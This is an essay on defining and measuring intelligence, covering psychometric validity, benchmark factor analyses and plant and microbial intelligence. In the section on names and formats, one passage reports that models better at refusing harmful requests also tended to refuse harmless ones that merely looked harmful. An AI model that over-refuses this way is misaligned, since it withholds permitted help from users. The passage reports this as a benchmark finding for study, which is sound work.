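The philosopher Ellen Fridland argues instead that learning is the criterion of intelligence and explains why we associate other features with it (in *Content and Consciousness Revisited*, edited by Muñoz-Suárez and De Brigard, 2015). On this account, learning is a change in behaviour, mental processing or representations that results from experience or reasoning and contributes to the subject's goals. It therefore has a flexibility condition (something changes) and a success condition (the change helps). A panic disorder that develops after an accident meets the first condition but not the second, so it isn't learned.

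Fridland applies this to four features, which only partly match Coelho Mollo's:

- **Flexibility** is worthless by itself. A driver who stops in the middle of the road to dance the mambo is not following a fixed routine, but isn't being intelligent either.
- **Transferability** means using in one setting what one learned in another. Applying yoga lessons to map reading is pointless unless it helps with the map.
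- **Manipulability** means that the agent, and not its surroundings, controls the behaviour. This also needs a connection to the agent's goals.
- **Appropriateness** supplies that connection but isn't enough without the ability to change. A student who answers "c" to every multiple-choice question is sometimes right, but would still have answered "c" if the right answer had been "b".

The first three features contribute change and the last contributes success. Fridland concludes that they indicate intelligence only because together they amount to learning.

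This is a good argument that intelligence requires both change and success, but it doesn't show that the change has to come from past experience. A finished chess program takes an undefended queen, but not when the queen is bait. It passes the test that the student fails, although it has learned nothing since its release. A system can therefore be flexible without being adaptive, if adaptivity means responding to the system's own past. If reading the current position also counts as experience or reasoning, then learning includes flexibility by definition and can hardly explain it. One could also say that the program's designers did the learning, and Fridland leaves open whether groups or whole species can learn, but a test of the program alone can't measure what its designers learned.

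Coelho Mollo stays neutral on whether learning explains the other features, and an evaluator can too. Both accounts require a goal before anyone can judge a change, so the evaluator has to establish or assign one first, then test whether the system's responses to new circumstances serve it, and then test whether experience helps the system respond in ways that serve it.

The dependence also makes some combinations of scores meaningless. A weather vane turns with every change in the wind, but if it has no goal, its turning is neither appropriate nor inappropriate. If an evaluator gave weather vanes zero for all three components and added them to a sample of agents, the three scores would correlate purely because of those zeros. It is better to leave flexibility and adaptivity blank for systems without goals.

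### When a test fails by agreeing too well

Psychologists often have to show that a test with a new name measures something new. The usual evidence is a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together across the people or systems tested. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that a test should correlate with other tests of the same trait (convergent validity) and correlate less with tests of different traits (discriminant validity), so a test can fail by correlating too highly with a test of something else.

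Their classic case is a test of social intelligence from George Washington University, which R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts covered memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognising other people's mental states. These parts correlated with one another at 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31, an average of 0.28. Their average correlation with parts of a mental alertness test that covered different kinds of task was slightly higher, at 0.33. The results were no evidence that the social intelligence test measured a separate ability.

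Campbell and Fiske also pointed out that every test combines a trait with a method, and two tests can correlate because they share either one. In a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty, and the two ratings correlated at 0.74. But ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy measured by a word-association test. Children who rated a classmate as polite apparently tended to rate that classmate well on everything. A shared method had a similar effect when an experimenter measured rats' hunger and thirst by how much they ran in an activity wheel. The two measures correlated at 0.87, about as highly as each did with a repeat of itself. Hunger measured by the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured by a box in which the rats had to cross an obstruction.

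A low correlation can also come from an unreliable test. A test's reliability is the correlation between its scores and those from a repeat or a very similar version. Under the usual assumptions about random error, two tests can't correlate more highly than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. In Kelley and Krey's study, the reliabilities were 0.82 for the courtesy ratings and 0.28 for the word-association test, so the limit was √(0.82 × 0.28) = 0.48, still far above the observed correlation of 0.13. An evaluator who finds that flexibility and adaptivity barely correlate should first check that each test's scores correlate with those from a repeat.

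Campbell and Fiske's solution was to measure several traits, each by several methods, and compare all the correlations. Marsh and colleagues still build on this design more than sixty years later. It involves four checks:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate well above zero.
2. They should correlate more highly than measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. They should also correlate more highly than measures of different traits by the same method.
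4. The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever method is used.

The first check tests convergent validity, and the other three test discriminant validity. The third check is hard to pass, and most of the examples Campbell and Fiske collected failed it.

### Two patterns of correlation

Suppose an evaluator tests 200 systems on the three components by two methods, grid games and office tasks such as booking travel. In the tables below, each row is a component as measured in the games and each column a component as measured in the office tasks. All the numbers are invented. This is one possible result:

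| Games | Office: goal-directedness | Office: flexibility | Office: adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Flexibility | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Adaptivity | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

The diagonal contains the correlations between two measures of the same component, which average 0.68. The correlations off the diagonal average 0.21. A system's flexibility in the games predicts its flexibility in the office fairly well but predicts the other two components poorly, which supports treating the three components as separate.

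The evaluator might instead find this:

| Games | Office: goal-directedness | Office: flexibility | Office: adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Flexibility | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Adaptivity | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Here the averages are 0.66 and 0.63. The tests still agree across methods, so they measure something consistently, but a system's adaptivity in the games predicts its flexibility in the office almost as well as its flexibility in the games does. A single common ability would explain this.

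*AI Cartography* (2026) writes the two extremes as statistical models. In one, each benchmark measures its own ability and the abilities are uncorrelated. In the other, a single general ability g explains everything that the scores have in common. If all the scores are on a standard scale, a system's score on test i in the second model is

yᵢ = λᵢ × g + eᵢ

- **g** is the system's general ability.
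- **λᵢ** is the test's *loading*, which describes how strongly the test depends on g.
- **eᵢ** is whatever else affects the score, and is unrelated from one test to another.

Since the tests share only g, the correlation between tests i and j is the product of their loadings, λᵢ × λⱼ. If every loading is 0.8, every correlation is 0.64, which is close to the second table. No choice of loadings gives the first table. With a single ability, the product of the two flexibility and goal-directedness correlations on the diagonal should equal the product of the two off the diagonal, because both contain the same four loadings. The products are nearly equal in the second table (0.66 × 0.65 = 0.43 and 0.62 × 0.63 = 0.39) but not in the first (0.70 × 0.65 = 0.46 and 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05).

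The comparison depends on using substantially different methods. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes asking a language model for the same thing directly, in a paraphrase and in another language. It gives the example of a model that explains a Bengali idiom correctly in English but fails in Bengali, so the model's apparent understanding depends on the language of the question. Changing the language is a demanding test, but using a paraphrase is closer to repeating the same test, which Campbell and Fiske would count as a check of reliability. Grid games and office tasks differ much more than a question and its paraphrase do. The harness is also part of the method, and changing it reversed the ranking of two leading models on ARC-AGI-3.

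### One environment with three changes

An evaluator with only three systems can't calculate a meaningful correlation between the scores. But an experiment that changes one thing at a time can show whether one score can change without the others in those systems.

Imagine a simulated stockroom with two hatches, one holding tea and the other coffee. A screen shows which item earns a point in this round. A sign shows which hatch holds which item. Each hatch opens only with a key of the right colour, out of four. Nothing in the room indicates the colour, which the evaluator picks at random for each session, so a system can find it only by trying keys. The evaluator varies three things independently:

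- **The value of the goal.** Either tea or coffee earns the point.
- **The rule.** The sign shows the usual arrangement, with tea on the left, or a swapped one.
- **Prior exposure.** The system has had no practice, or 20 practice rounds with feedback, the usual arrangement and the same key colour.

This gives eight conditions. In each, the system makes one scored choice of hatch and key without feedback, and the evaluator repeats this many times with fresh copies.

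The evaluator tests three systems. The first is a fixed program that goes left for tea and right for coffee and always uses the red key. The second is a language model with frozen weights, and its harness clears its context after every round. The third is an agent that learns from practice. The invented results below for the choice of hatch come from the sessions with practice.

| | Right choice | Fixed program | Frozen model | Learning agent |
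|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes left: tea wanted, usual sign | Left | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| Goes left: coffee wanted, usual sign | Right | 0% | 4% | 3% |
| Goes left: tea wanted, swapped sign | Right | 100% | 6% | 70% |
| Goes left: coffee wanted, swapped sign | Left | 0% | 94% | 30% |
| Picks the right key, no practice | – | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Picks the right key, after practice | – | 25% | 25% | 85% |

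The index of goal-directedness, G, measures how much the choice of hatch depends on which item is valuable while the sign shows the usual arrangement:

G = P(left | tea, usual) − P(left | coffee, usual)

P(left | tea, usual) is the share of rounds in which the system goes left when its goal is tea and the sign is as usual. The frozen model scores 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92. A system that always goes left scores 0.

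Flexibility, F, measures how much the choice changes in the right direction when the wanted item stays the same and the sign changes. It is the average for the two items:

F = ½ × [P(left | tea, usual) − P(left | tea, swapped) + P(left | coffee, swapped) − P(left | coffee, usual)]

For the learning agent, this is ½ × [(0.97 − 0.70) + (0.30 − 0.03)] = 0.27.

Adaptivity, A, measures how much practice improves the choice of key, as a share of the possible improvement. K₀ is the share of right keys without practice and K₂₀ the share after 20 rounds:

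A = (K₂₀ − K₀) / (1 − K₀)

The learning agent scores (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.80.

| | Goal-directedness | Flexibility | Adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Frozen model | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Learning agent | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.80 |

The frozen model scores higher than the learning agent on flexibility but lower on adaptivity, which a single ability can't easily explain. If the learning agent had also scored 0.90 for flexibility, the three systems could have been ranked, with each at least roughly matching the one below it and succeeding on one more test. A single ability could explain that ranking if the adaptivity test were the hardest and the goal test the easiest.

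Because the design includes every combination of value, sign and amount of practice, the evaluator can also see whether one component affects another. Suppose the learning agent's flexibility is 0.85 without practice and 0.27 with it. Practice has taught the agent which key to use, but it has also made the agent less flexible by giving it a habit of going left for tea, which now often overrides the sign. An evaluator who tested only experienced agents might have concluded that this agent couldn't read signs.

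The conceptual dependence is visible in the formulas, because F can be rewritten as the average of G and the same kind of response to value under the swapped sign. A system that goes wherever the sign says "tea", whichever item is wanted, therefore scores 0 for flexibility even though it keeps changing hatches. G limits F but doesn't determine it, so a system with a G of 1 can have any flexibility from 0 to 1, and one with a G of 0 can't score above 0.5. Both formulas use the rounds with the usual sign, so lucky choices in those rounds could raise both scores. The evaluator should therefore calculate G and F from separate sets of rounds.

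The evaluator also has to decide which measure each change counts towards. A user who moves from Leeds to York changes the goal, and a test of switching could reasonably include this change. In the stockroom, a change of goal counts only towards goal-directedness. Counting it towards flexibility too would make the two scores more closely related for no good reason.

These invented numbers show only that the three profiles are coherent, and real systems may never produce them. The stockroom task is also only one method. A sign in it announces the rule change, so the task doesn't test whether a system notices an unannounced change. To apply Campbell and Fiske's checks, the evaluator would have to run the same three contrasts in very different tasks and with many more systems.

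### How AI benchmark scores correlate

No published factor analysis has yet done this with a large sample of AI systems. The existing ones use ordinary benchmarks, mostly of knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions. Factor analysis is a method for finding a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that could account for the correlations between many tests. In people, a single factor usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores on a set of mental tests. In language models, a single factor often accounts for more.

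Haznitrama and colleagues, who adapted the card-sorting test, also analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. They took this to mean that many benchmarks measure the same underlying thing.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports a similar result for newer models. Zhu used a July 2026 leaderboard with complete scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and only one factor was stronger than those that random data of the same size would produce. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variation that the benchmarks shared.

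Much of this could be because newer models tend to be better at everything, just as older children tend to know more words. Release date explained about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor. After Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date, the factor's share fell to 59.6 per cent, although the size of the fall was very uncertain. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found something similar in 19 older models. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation on five benchmarks, and 77 per cent once the trend over time was removed. A common factor evidently remains among models of about the same age.

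Krakauer also looked for narrower abilities under the general one. After removing the first component, Krakauer found that 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks were negative and that all ten averaged −0.24, and reads this as a sign of specialised abilities hidden by the general one. But all five benchmarks contributed almost equally to the component, so removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to roughly zero. Five such numbers must have an average correlation of about −1/4, whatever the models are like. The more interesting result is that two advanced tests of mathematics and science still correlated at 0.59, and two tests of school arithmetic and coding at 0.53, though with 19 models this is only a hint of specialised abilities.

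The number of factors researchers find also depends on their method. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 analysis of 29 models that found three factors (language modelling, comprehension and reasoning). Zhu cites another analysis that found eight factors in 60 models. These results may be compatible, because researchers use different rules for deciding when a factor is strong enough to keep.

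Zhu therefore added a second test, hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven, using either their average or three factors. The three factors predicted the hidden scores on benchmarks of professional work slightly better than the average did, even though those benchmarks had not formed a factor of their own. But the average alone explained 77 per cent of the variation in these scores, and it predicted them better than the factors did with a different family of prediction methods. The small improvement shows that a second ability can help prediction even when it is too weak to count as a factor. An evaluator should run both tests before merging three scores into one.

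### Names and formats

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's ideas more directly. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks with unusable rankings, and grouped the rest by what their makers said they measured.

Desai and colleagues found no sign in models' scores that reasoning benchmarks and knowledge benchmarks measure different things. Models' rankings on a reasoning benchmark often agreed as closely with their rankings on a knowledge benchmark as with those on another reasoning benchmark. Desai and colleagues also predicted whether models would answer individual questions correctly, using either one ability score per model or a separate score for each benchmark. Separate scores improved a standard measure of accuracy, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1, by 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning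 and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning.

Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. The effect of format was especially clear when another language model graded free-form answers. If an evaluator tested flexibility with multiple-choice questions and adaptivity with long games, a low correlation between the two scores might reflect only the difference in format.

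The BBQ benchmark is meant to test social bias, but it appeared to measure something else. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. The models' accuracy rankings on BBQ were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. A flexibility test can also measure the wrong ability, as card sorting did when models failed it because they couldn't read the pictures.

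Scores on some benchmarks did diverge clearly. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that merely looked harmful. Researchers had designed the over-refusal tests to catch this fault, which refusal tests alone could not. This is encouraging for evaluating the three components, because scores are more likely to diverge if evaluators build the tests around cases, like the stockroom, where one ability helps and the other doesn't.

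Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability, which may explain why reasoning and knowledge looked alike. *AGC-Bench* (2026), a test of creativity, suggests a way to do so. It found a single creativity factor across 83 models and six kinds of creative task. To check that this factor wasn't just general ability, the paper used the models' scores on letter puzzles to predict their creativity, then analysed only the part of their creativity scores that the puzzles didn't predict. The factor remained, but the puzzles measure general ability imperfectly, so some general ability could have remained too. An evaluator could do the same for flexibility, preferably with a broad set of benchmarks instead of one puzzle, and check whether the unpredicted parts of the flexibility scores in games and office tasks still agree.

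### What a general factor would show

If a large study found that goal-directedness, flexibility and adaptivity all had high loadings on a single factor, using all three scores to rank the systems in that study would add little to using one. Someone choosing between those systems could save time by running only the quickest test. The result would also be a reason to doubt that any one of them was unusually flexible for its overall level, unless the difference was large and appeared again with another method.

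A correlation among the three measures would not show that a single ability causes good performance on all of them. Krakauer distinguishes a general factor, which is a statistical regularity, from a general ability, which is a cause, and mentions psychological theories in which the factor arises without the ability. In one of these, from the early twentieth century, each test draws on many small, independent skills. Suppose there are 100 such skills, all equally important, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Two tests will share about 36 skills, so they will correlate at about 36/60 = 0.6. A factor analysis will find a strong general factor, although nothing in the system corresponds to it. Tests of the three components overlap in much the same way, since nearly all of them require a model to read instructions, keep track of a situation and plan a few steps ahead.

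The factor could also come from how companies build models. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and developers work to improve scores on many known benchmarks at once. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, would describe general artificial intelligence by the variation that different performances share. But they reserve the word "intelligence" for the ability to achieve novel goals, and treat success on material a system has trained for as achievement or expertise. A common factor in benchmark scores may therefore be general achievement, and adaptivity on unfamiliar tasks could still vary independently of it.

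A general factor also wouldn't show that the components must rise and fall together in the next system. A factor analysis describes the systems in its sample, and a new design can break the pattern. More powerful cars are usually faster, for example, but a tractor has a powerful engine and is slow. The block-stacking experiment gives a small sign of this, since the models ranked differently on goal-directedness than on performance.

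Low correlations would be equally inconclusive about causes. If an evaluator includes only the best models, correlations may be low because those models barely differ, just as height is a weak predictor of success among professional basketball players.

Changing one part of a system gives better evidence than comparing many finished systems. In the stockroom, the evaluator could let the frozen model keep its notes between rounds. If its adaptivity rose from 0 to 0.80 while its goal-directedness and flexibility stayed above 0.90, memory would matter for adaptivity and hardly at all for the other two. Even then, all three scores could depend largely on one mechanism, because the same language model would still be reading the screen, the sign and its own notes. The evaluator cannot confirm or exclude this from performance scores alone.

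## Deciding whether narrow and simple systems count as intelligent

Even if goal-directedness, flexibility and adaptivity are separate abilities, scoring a system on each doesn't settle whether it is intelligent. Evaluators still have to decide how much of each ability is enough, and whether it matters that a system has them in only one kind of task. Critics of minimal definitions of intelligence expect many ordinary machines to qualify.

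### Six systems and three conditions

A heating controller illustrates the critics' case. Any regulator has something like a goal, since it holds a quantity at a set value, and it responds when that quantity changes. A plain thermostat can even get the maximum score on the prediction-based measure of goal-directedness. It lacks adaptivity, but engineers can add that with a few lines of code.

A thermostat might control a heater in a house where each unit of power keeps the rooms one degree warmer than the air outside. The target is 20 degrees, so when it is 10 degrees outside, the heater runs at 10 units. If the outdoor temperature then falls to 5, the house cools to 15. Once an hour, the thermostat adds half a unit of power for each degree the house is below the target, so the house warms to 17.5 degrees, then 18.75, then 19.4. This method, which engineers call *integral control*, sets the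 power using the running total of past errors, so the thermostat's history improves what it does. It would also make up for a heater that lost half its strength.

Bacteria use the same method in *chemotaxis*, their movement towards food and away from harmful substances. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* reports that a feedback loop of the kind engineers call integral lets these cells adjust to any constant environment. According to *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology*, the receptors of the gut bacterium *E. coli* become less sensitive as food increases, so the cell responds to proportional changes. A rise from 10 to 11 units of food has about the same effect as a rise from 1,000 to 1,100.

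The table applies the three conditions to these two systems and four others.

| System | Goal-directed | Flexible | Adaptive | Passes all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Keeps the room at 20 degrees | Slightly: switches with the temperature | No | No |
| Self-adjusting thermostat | The same | Slightly: also makes up for a weak heater | Yes: corrects itself from past errors | Yes, barely |
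| Regression model that predicts house prices | Arguably: reduces its prediction error | Slightly: gives new answers for new houses | While someone is fitting it to data, but not afterwards | Arguably |
| Chess program | Tries to win | Yes, within chess | Only if it learns from its own games | Only if it keeps learning |
| Bacterium | Moves towards food | Yes: responds to food, harm and its own energy level | Briefly: adjusts to recent conditions | Yes, on a loose reading |
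| Plant | Grows towards light and water | Yes: changes its shape to suit the conditions | Yes: defends itself faster after an earlier attack | Yes, on a loose reading |

The definition excludes a rock, which has no goal, and Wikipedia, an example from Amii, which stores a huge amount of information but can't learn to do anything with it. Oddly, it also excludes a finished chess program that could beat any human player, because the program never learns, even though the self-adjusting thermostat counts as intelligent.

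An evaluator could make the test of adaptivity stricter by repeating the same change several times and requiring the system to get faster at handling it. The self-adjusting thermostat, which uses simple integral control, would fail. It has to correct the error from scratch each time, so it takes as long to warm the house on the tenth cold night as on the first. The stricter test would only narrow the problem, because a thermostat that learns the household's routine starts heating early once it has picked up the pattern and would still pass.

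### Accepting that everything is slightly intelligent

One can answer the thermostat objection by accepting it. On the liberal view, all six systems are intelligent to some degree, and the interesting question is how intelligent each one is.

*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* argues from evolution that simple systems can have goals. Whatever goals and preferences are, the complex ones must have developed from simpler versions. Tracing a mental capacity back through an animal's ancestors leads to forms so simple that it seems natural to ask whether they are mental or just physics, but the paper calls that question misguided. Its proposed "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity is a simple circuit that holds a quantity steady.

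The argument gives a good reason not to expect a sharp line between systems with goals and systems without them. But a word can apply at one end of a gradual change and not at the other. A newborn baby isn't slightly adult, for example, even though people become adults gradually. Calling the thermostat slightly intelligent therefore needs a further reason, such as that the description helps to explain or predict something.

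Palanca-Castan, Sánchez Tajadura and Cofré (2021), in *Towards an interdisciplinary framework about intelligence*, keep the gradual scale but replace the word "intelligence" with "purposeful behavior", because they think "intelligence" is too closely tied to human abilities to be useful for comparing squid, software and trees. They compare systems on three dimensions: access to information, information processing, and *behavioural space*, the range of behaviours a system can produce. A thermostat has the minimum on each, because it reads one sensor, compares the reading with one value and switches one circuit. A library has plenty of information but can't act on it, and a calculator processes information but does nothing on its own initiative, so neither has purposeful behaviour at all.

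### Plants and microbes

Some biologists accept a definition of intelligence that includes plants. In *Plant Intelligence from a Comparative Psychology Perspective*, Castiello (2023) asks whether plants are intelligent and answers, "Yes, of course they are."

The plant physiologist Anthony Trewavas has defended this view for more than twenty years. In *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)*, Trewavas (2026) defines intelligence as "adaptively variable behavior during the lifetime of the individual", where adaptive behaviour is whatever improves an organism's chance of survival. In this sense, a zebra that runs from a lion is intelligent, as are an amoeba that eats a dormant microbe but rejects a grain of sand of the same size, and a climbing plant whose tendril tries holes in a post until it finds one that fits.

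One of Trewavas's main examples comes from the biologist Sonia Sultan, who grew inbred plants of the genus *Polygonum* in different conditions. In dry soil, the plants grew far more root and much less shoot. In shade, they grew much larger leaves, which caught more of the scarce light. Trewavas also argues that plants are goal-directed, because a flowering plant can develop from a seed, a cutting or even a single cell and can recover from many kinds of damage as it develops, an ability Nagel called plasticity.

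These examples show flexibility. But Trewavas, like Poth and colleagues, uses "adaptive" in a sense that doesn't require learning. Trewavas accepts the consequence that "life itself is intelligent". If every living thing qualifies because it behaves in ways that keep it alive, calling an organism intelligent adds little to calling it alive.

*Intelligence, Cognition, and Language of Green Plants* applies a stricter standard, taken from Legg and Hutter's summary of the definitions they collected. An intelligent agent interacts with its environment, succeeds at some objective, and can adapt to different objectives or environments. The paper argues that wild plants meet all of these requirements. They respond to competitors and other stresses, and their objective is reproductive success, which one can estimate by counting seeds. The plants that adapt best produce the most seeds. This is a fair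 case that plants can adapt to different environments, but it doesn't show that they can adapt to different objectives, because a plant's objective never changes.

Defenders of microbial intelligence also emphasise adaptation. *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* treats robust adaptation as an important feature of microbial intelligence, and includes both fast chemical responses and slower ones that involve gene mutations. Mutations change a population over generations, so they wouldn't count as adaptivity in a single cell. *The cognitive cell* quotes the philosopher Karl Popper's remark that "from the amoeba to Einstein is just one step", and traces the idea that microbes know something about their world to the start of the twentieth century.

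Critics answer that the mechanisms are often very simple. *Cell consciousness* (2024) points out that many bacterial responses rely on a two-step chemical reaction, and that most of a bacterium's sensory pathways work independently, with no common process for making decisions. Under a behavioural definition, the simplicity of the mechanism doesn't matter, but independent pathways should affect behaviour, since a cell that can't combine signals can't trade one off against another. Chemotaxis is a partial exception. According to *Grounding cognition*, it works over food concentrations that differ by a factor of 100,000 and responds to the cell's energy level and the presence of other bacteria. An experimenter could test for a trade-off by putting food and a mild poison in the same place and seeing whether hungry cells accept more poison than well-fed ones.

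Robinson, Draguhn and Taiz (2020), in *Plant “intelligence” changes nothing*, are equally sceptical about plants. They accept that plants are intelligent only in the very loose sense in which phones are called smart. They argue partly that plants have no neurons and nothing equivalent to a brain, but this can't settle the question if intelligence is defined by behaviour. They also deny that there is solid evidence of memory in plants, a claim about behaviour that experiments can test.

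### Peas in a maze

The best-known experiment on plant learning copied Ivan Pavlov's work with dogs, which learned to salivate at a sound that signalled food. *Learning by Association in Plants* (Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, 2016) tested whether pea seedlings could learn that moving air signals light.

1. Each seedling grew in the dark at the bottom of a Y-shaped tube. There were three training sessions a day for three days. In each, a fan blew into one arm of the tube for 90 minutes, and a blue light came on for an hour, starting 60 minutes after the fan.
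2. For some seedlings, the fan and the light were always in the same arm. For others, they were always in opposite arms. The researchers kept changing which arm had the light, so its earlier position was a poor guide.
3. On the fourth day, when the seedlings were about to reach the fork, the light stayed off. Some seedlings got only the fan, placed so that it pointed to the arm where the light had *not* last been. The rest got nothing.
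4. The next morning, the researchers recorded which arm each seedling had grown into.

All 19 seedlings tested with neither fan nor light grew towards where the light had last been. Of the seedlings tested with the fan, 62 per cent grew towards it when it had previously been on the same side as the light, and 69 per cent grew away from it when it had been on the opposite side. Gagliano and colleagues concluded that the peas had learned to associate the fan with the light's position, and that this learning had overridden their natural tendency to grow towards light.

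These percentages come from groups of 13, so 17 of the 26 seedlings grew where the fan predicted. If each had grown into an arm at random, 17 or more would have matched the prediction in about one in twelve experiments. The strong evidence is therefore the contrast with the undisturbed seedlings, but learning isn't the only possible explanation for it. The fan might have disrupted growth towards the light, leaving the seedlings to grow at random. In a second experiment, most of the seedlings trained during their daytime again grew towards the fan, which somewhat supports learning.

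Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with more plants and an observer who didn't know which treatment each plant had received. Markel compared 103 trained plants that got the fan on the last day with 100 that didn't, and found no significant difference in either version of the training. A fan also didn't significantly disrupt growth in plants trained with light alone. But the undisturbed plants had only a slight tendency to grow towards the last light, so there was little for a fan to disrupt.

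That weak response to light became the main point of dispute. In *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020) replied that Pavlov's method works only if the subject reliably responds to the reward. They suspected that Markel's mazes stood too close together in a small cabinet and that stray light had confused the plants. In *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, Markel (2020) compared the two set-ups and argued that the differences couldn't explain the result.

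If the light didn't steer Markel's plants, the failed repeat is weak evidence that peas can't learn. But the original finding still has no independent support. FORRT's *Learning by Association in Plants*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists only Markel's attempt and records it as a failure. MINT Lab, which studies plant behaviour, also tried to repeat the experiment. Its *A case study of learning in plants* identifies 11 problems that researchers must deal with first, from how they transplant the seedlings to how they design the apparatus.

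Plants can meet the three-part definition without this experiment. Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, reviews the evidence for several kinds of plant memory and regards *priming* as well established. After an insect or a disease attacks a plant, its defences stay ready, so it responds faster and more effectively to the next attack. The plant has changed its behaviour appropriately in response to its own past. Rosciglione calls this physiological memory and doesn't think it is enough to establish cognition. The human immune system does something similar after a vaccination, and few people would call it intelligent.

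Rosciglione concludes that the controversy comes from different concepts of intelligence, not from conflicting observations. This holds for the *Polygonum* plants, whose growth nobody disputes, but not for the peas, where two laboratories ran nearly the same experiment and got different results.

### Requiring the word to explain something

Coelho Mollo rejects the liberal view, which counts plants and bacteria as slightly intelligent, because calling a system intelligent should tell us more than calling it cognitive. Further research may show that plants and bacteria are cognitive. If it does, adding that they have a low level of intelligence would tell us almost nothing more.

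A liberal could reply that the scale still matters, because crows are much further along it than bacteria. Coelho Mollo answers that the liberal then needs extra distinctions to mark the difference between crows and bacteria, and those distinctions serve the same purpose as a threshold. A conservative who carefully described everything below the threshold would likewise end up with the liberal's scale, so the two views would differ only in terminology. The choice between them is then mostly about which wording misleads people less, and the conservative has the better case on that point. A zookeeper who hears that a new animal is intelligent will check the latches, because the animal may solve problems that nobody set for it, whereas no one could draw a similar conclusion from hearing that a thermostat is intelligent.

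The argument fits organisms better than machines. On many accounts a thermostat isn't cognitive, so calling it slightly intelligent would convey something that "cognitive" doesn't. But engineers already have more exact terms for it, such as "regulator" and "feedback controller".

Coelho Mollo counts a system as intelligent if its behaviour is general and flexible enough. How much is enough depends on where the word "intelligent" is useful for explanation and for practical purposes. A fungus that showed all four features of intelligent behaviour often enough would count as intelligent.

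Chess and Go programs don't count as intelligent. Coelho Mollo describes Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the program that beat leading Go players, as rational without being intelligent. They meet a standard of optimal choice by choosing winning moves, but only within one game. Coelho Mollo calls this "pointillist" rationality and doubts that such programs are even cognitive. The description is useful because it lets us give a program full credit for its chess without suggesting that it could do anything else, though it sounds strange to deny intelligence to a program that makes better decisions at its game than any person.

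Amii excludes regression models for a similar reason. They store what they have learned and can handle new examples, but each performs only one task.

### How many tasks a system can do

Requiring generality works only if an evaluator can count tasks, and the count depends on how the evaluator divides them up. If a regression model predicts house prices in fifty cities, that could count as one task or fifty. Likewise, a plant's ability to cope with drought, shade, caterpillars and winter could count as four tasks or as the single task of surviving.

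Palanca-Castan and colleagues compare AlphaGo with a crab. AlphaGo can do everything possible within its own world of stones and a board, but they argue for counting behaviours in absolute terms rather than relative to each system's own world. A crab could put a stone anywhere on a real board, and it can also catch prey, moult, dig holes and regulate its body, so its behavioural space is vastly larger.

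Counting in absolute terms doesn't settle what to count. Here are two invented lists of tasks, with the number that each can do well:

| Tasks on the list | AlphaGo | Crab |
|---|---|---|
| Playing Go, catching prey, digging, hiding, moulting | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Go openings, capturing stones, defending territory, Go endgames, feeding, staying safe | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The first list seems more sensible because we already think of Go as one activity. A behavioural space also includes anything a system can do, whether or not it is appropriate. Generality requires appropriate behaviour, so a crab that pushes stones around a board without playing Go gets no credit for those moves.

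The count is less arbitrary if two tasks are treated as different only when solving one is little help with the other. ARC-AGI-3 did roughly this, using program length to check that its games were different. By that standard, Go openings and endgames probably overlap a great deal, while Go and digging share almost nothing. But the method is of little use outside software, because nobody can write the shortest program that would reproduce a crab's behaviour.

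Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there is no unique scale of general intelligence. Scoring it requires dividing mental life into types of task, giving each type a weight, measuring performance on all of them, and combining the results. The method for combining them must also handle systems that are very good at one thing and very bad at another. Each step allows many reasonable choices, so one model might give a system a score of 3.56 while another, about equally plausible, would give a very different score.

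A single ability underlying all performance could provide a natural scale for intelligence, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one exists. Recognising objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, and they see no reason to think that it draws on the same ability as solving verbal puzzles. A measure that left out vision would ignore a large part of most people's mental life, but nobody can justify a particular weight for including it. They conclude that all intelligences are narrow in some ways and general in others, with no sharp break between narrow and general intelligence.

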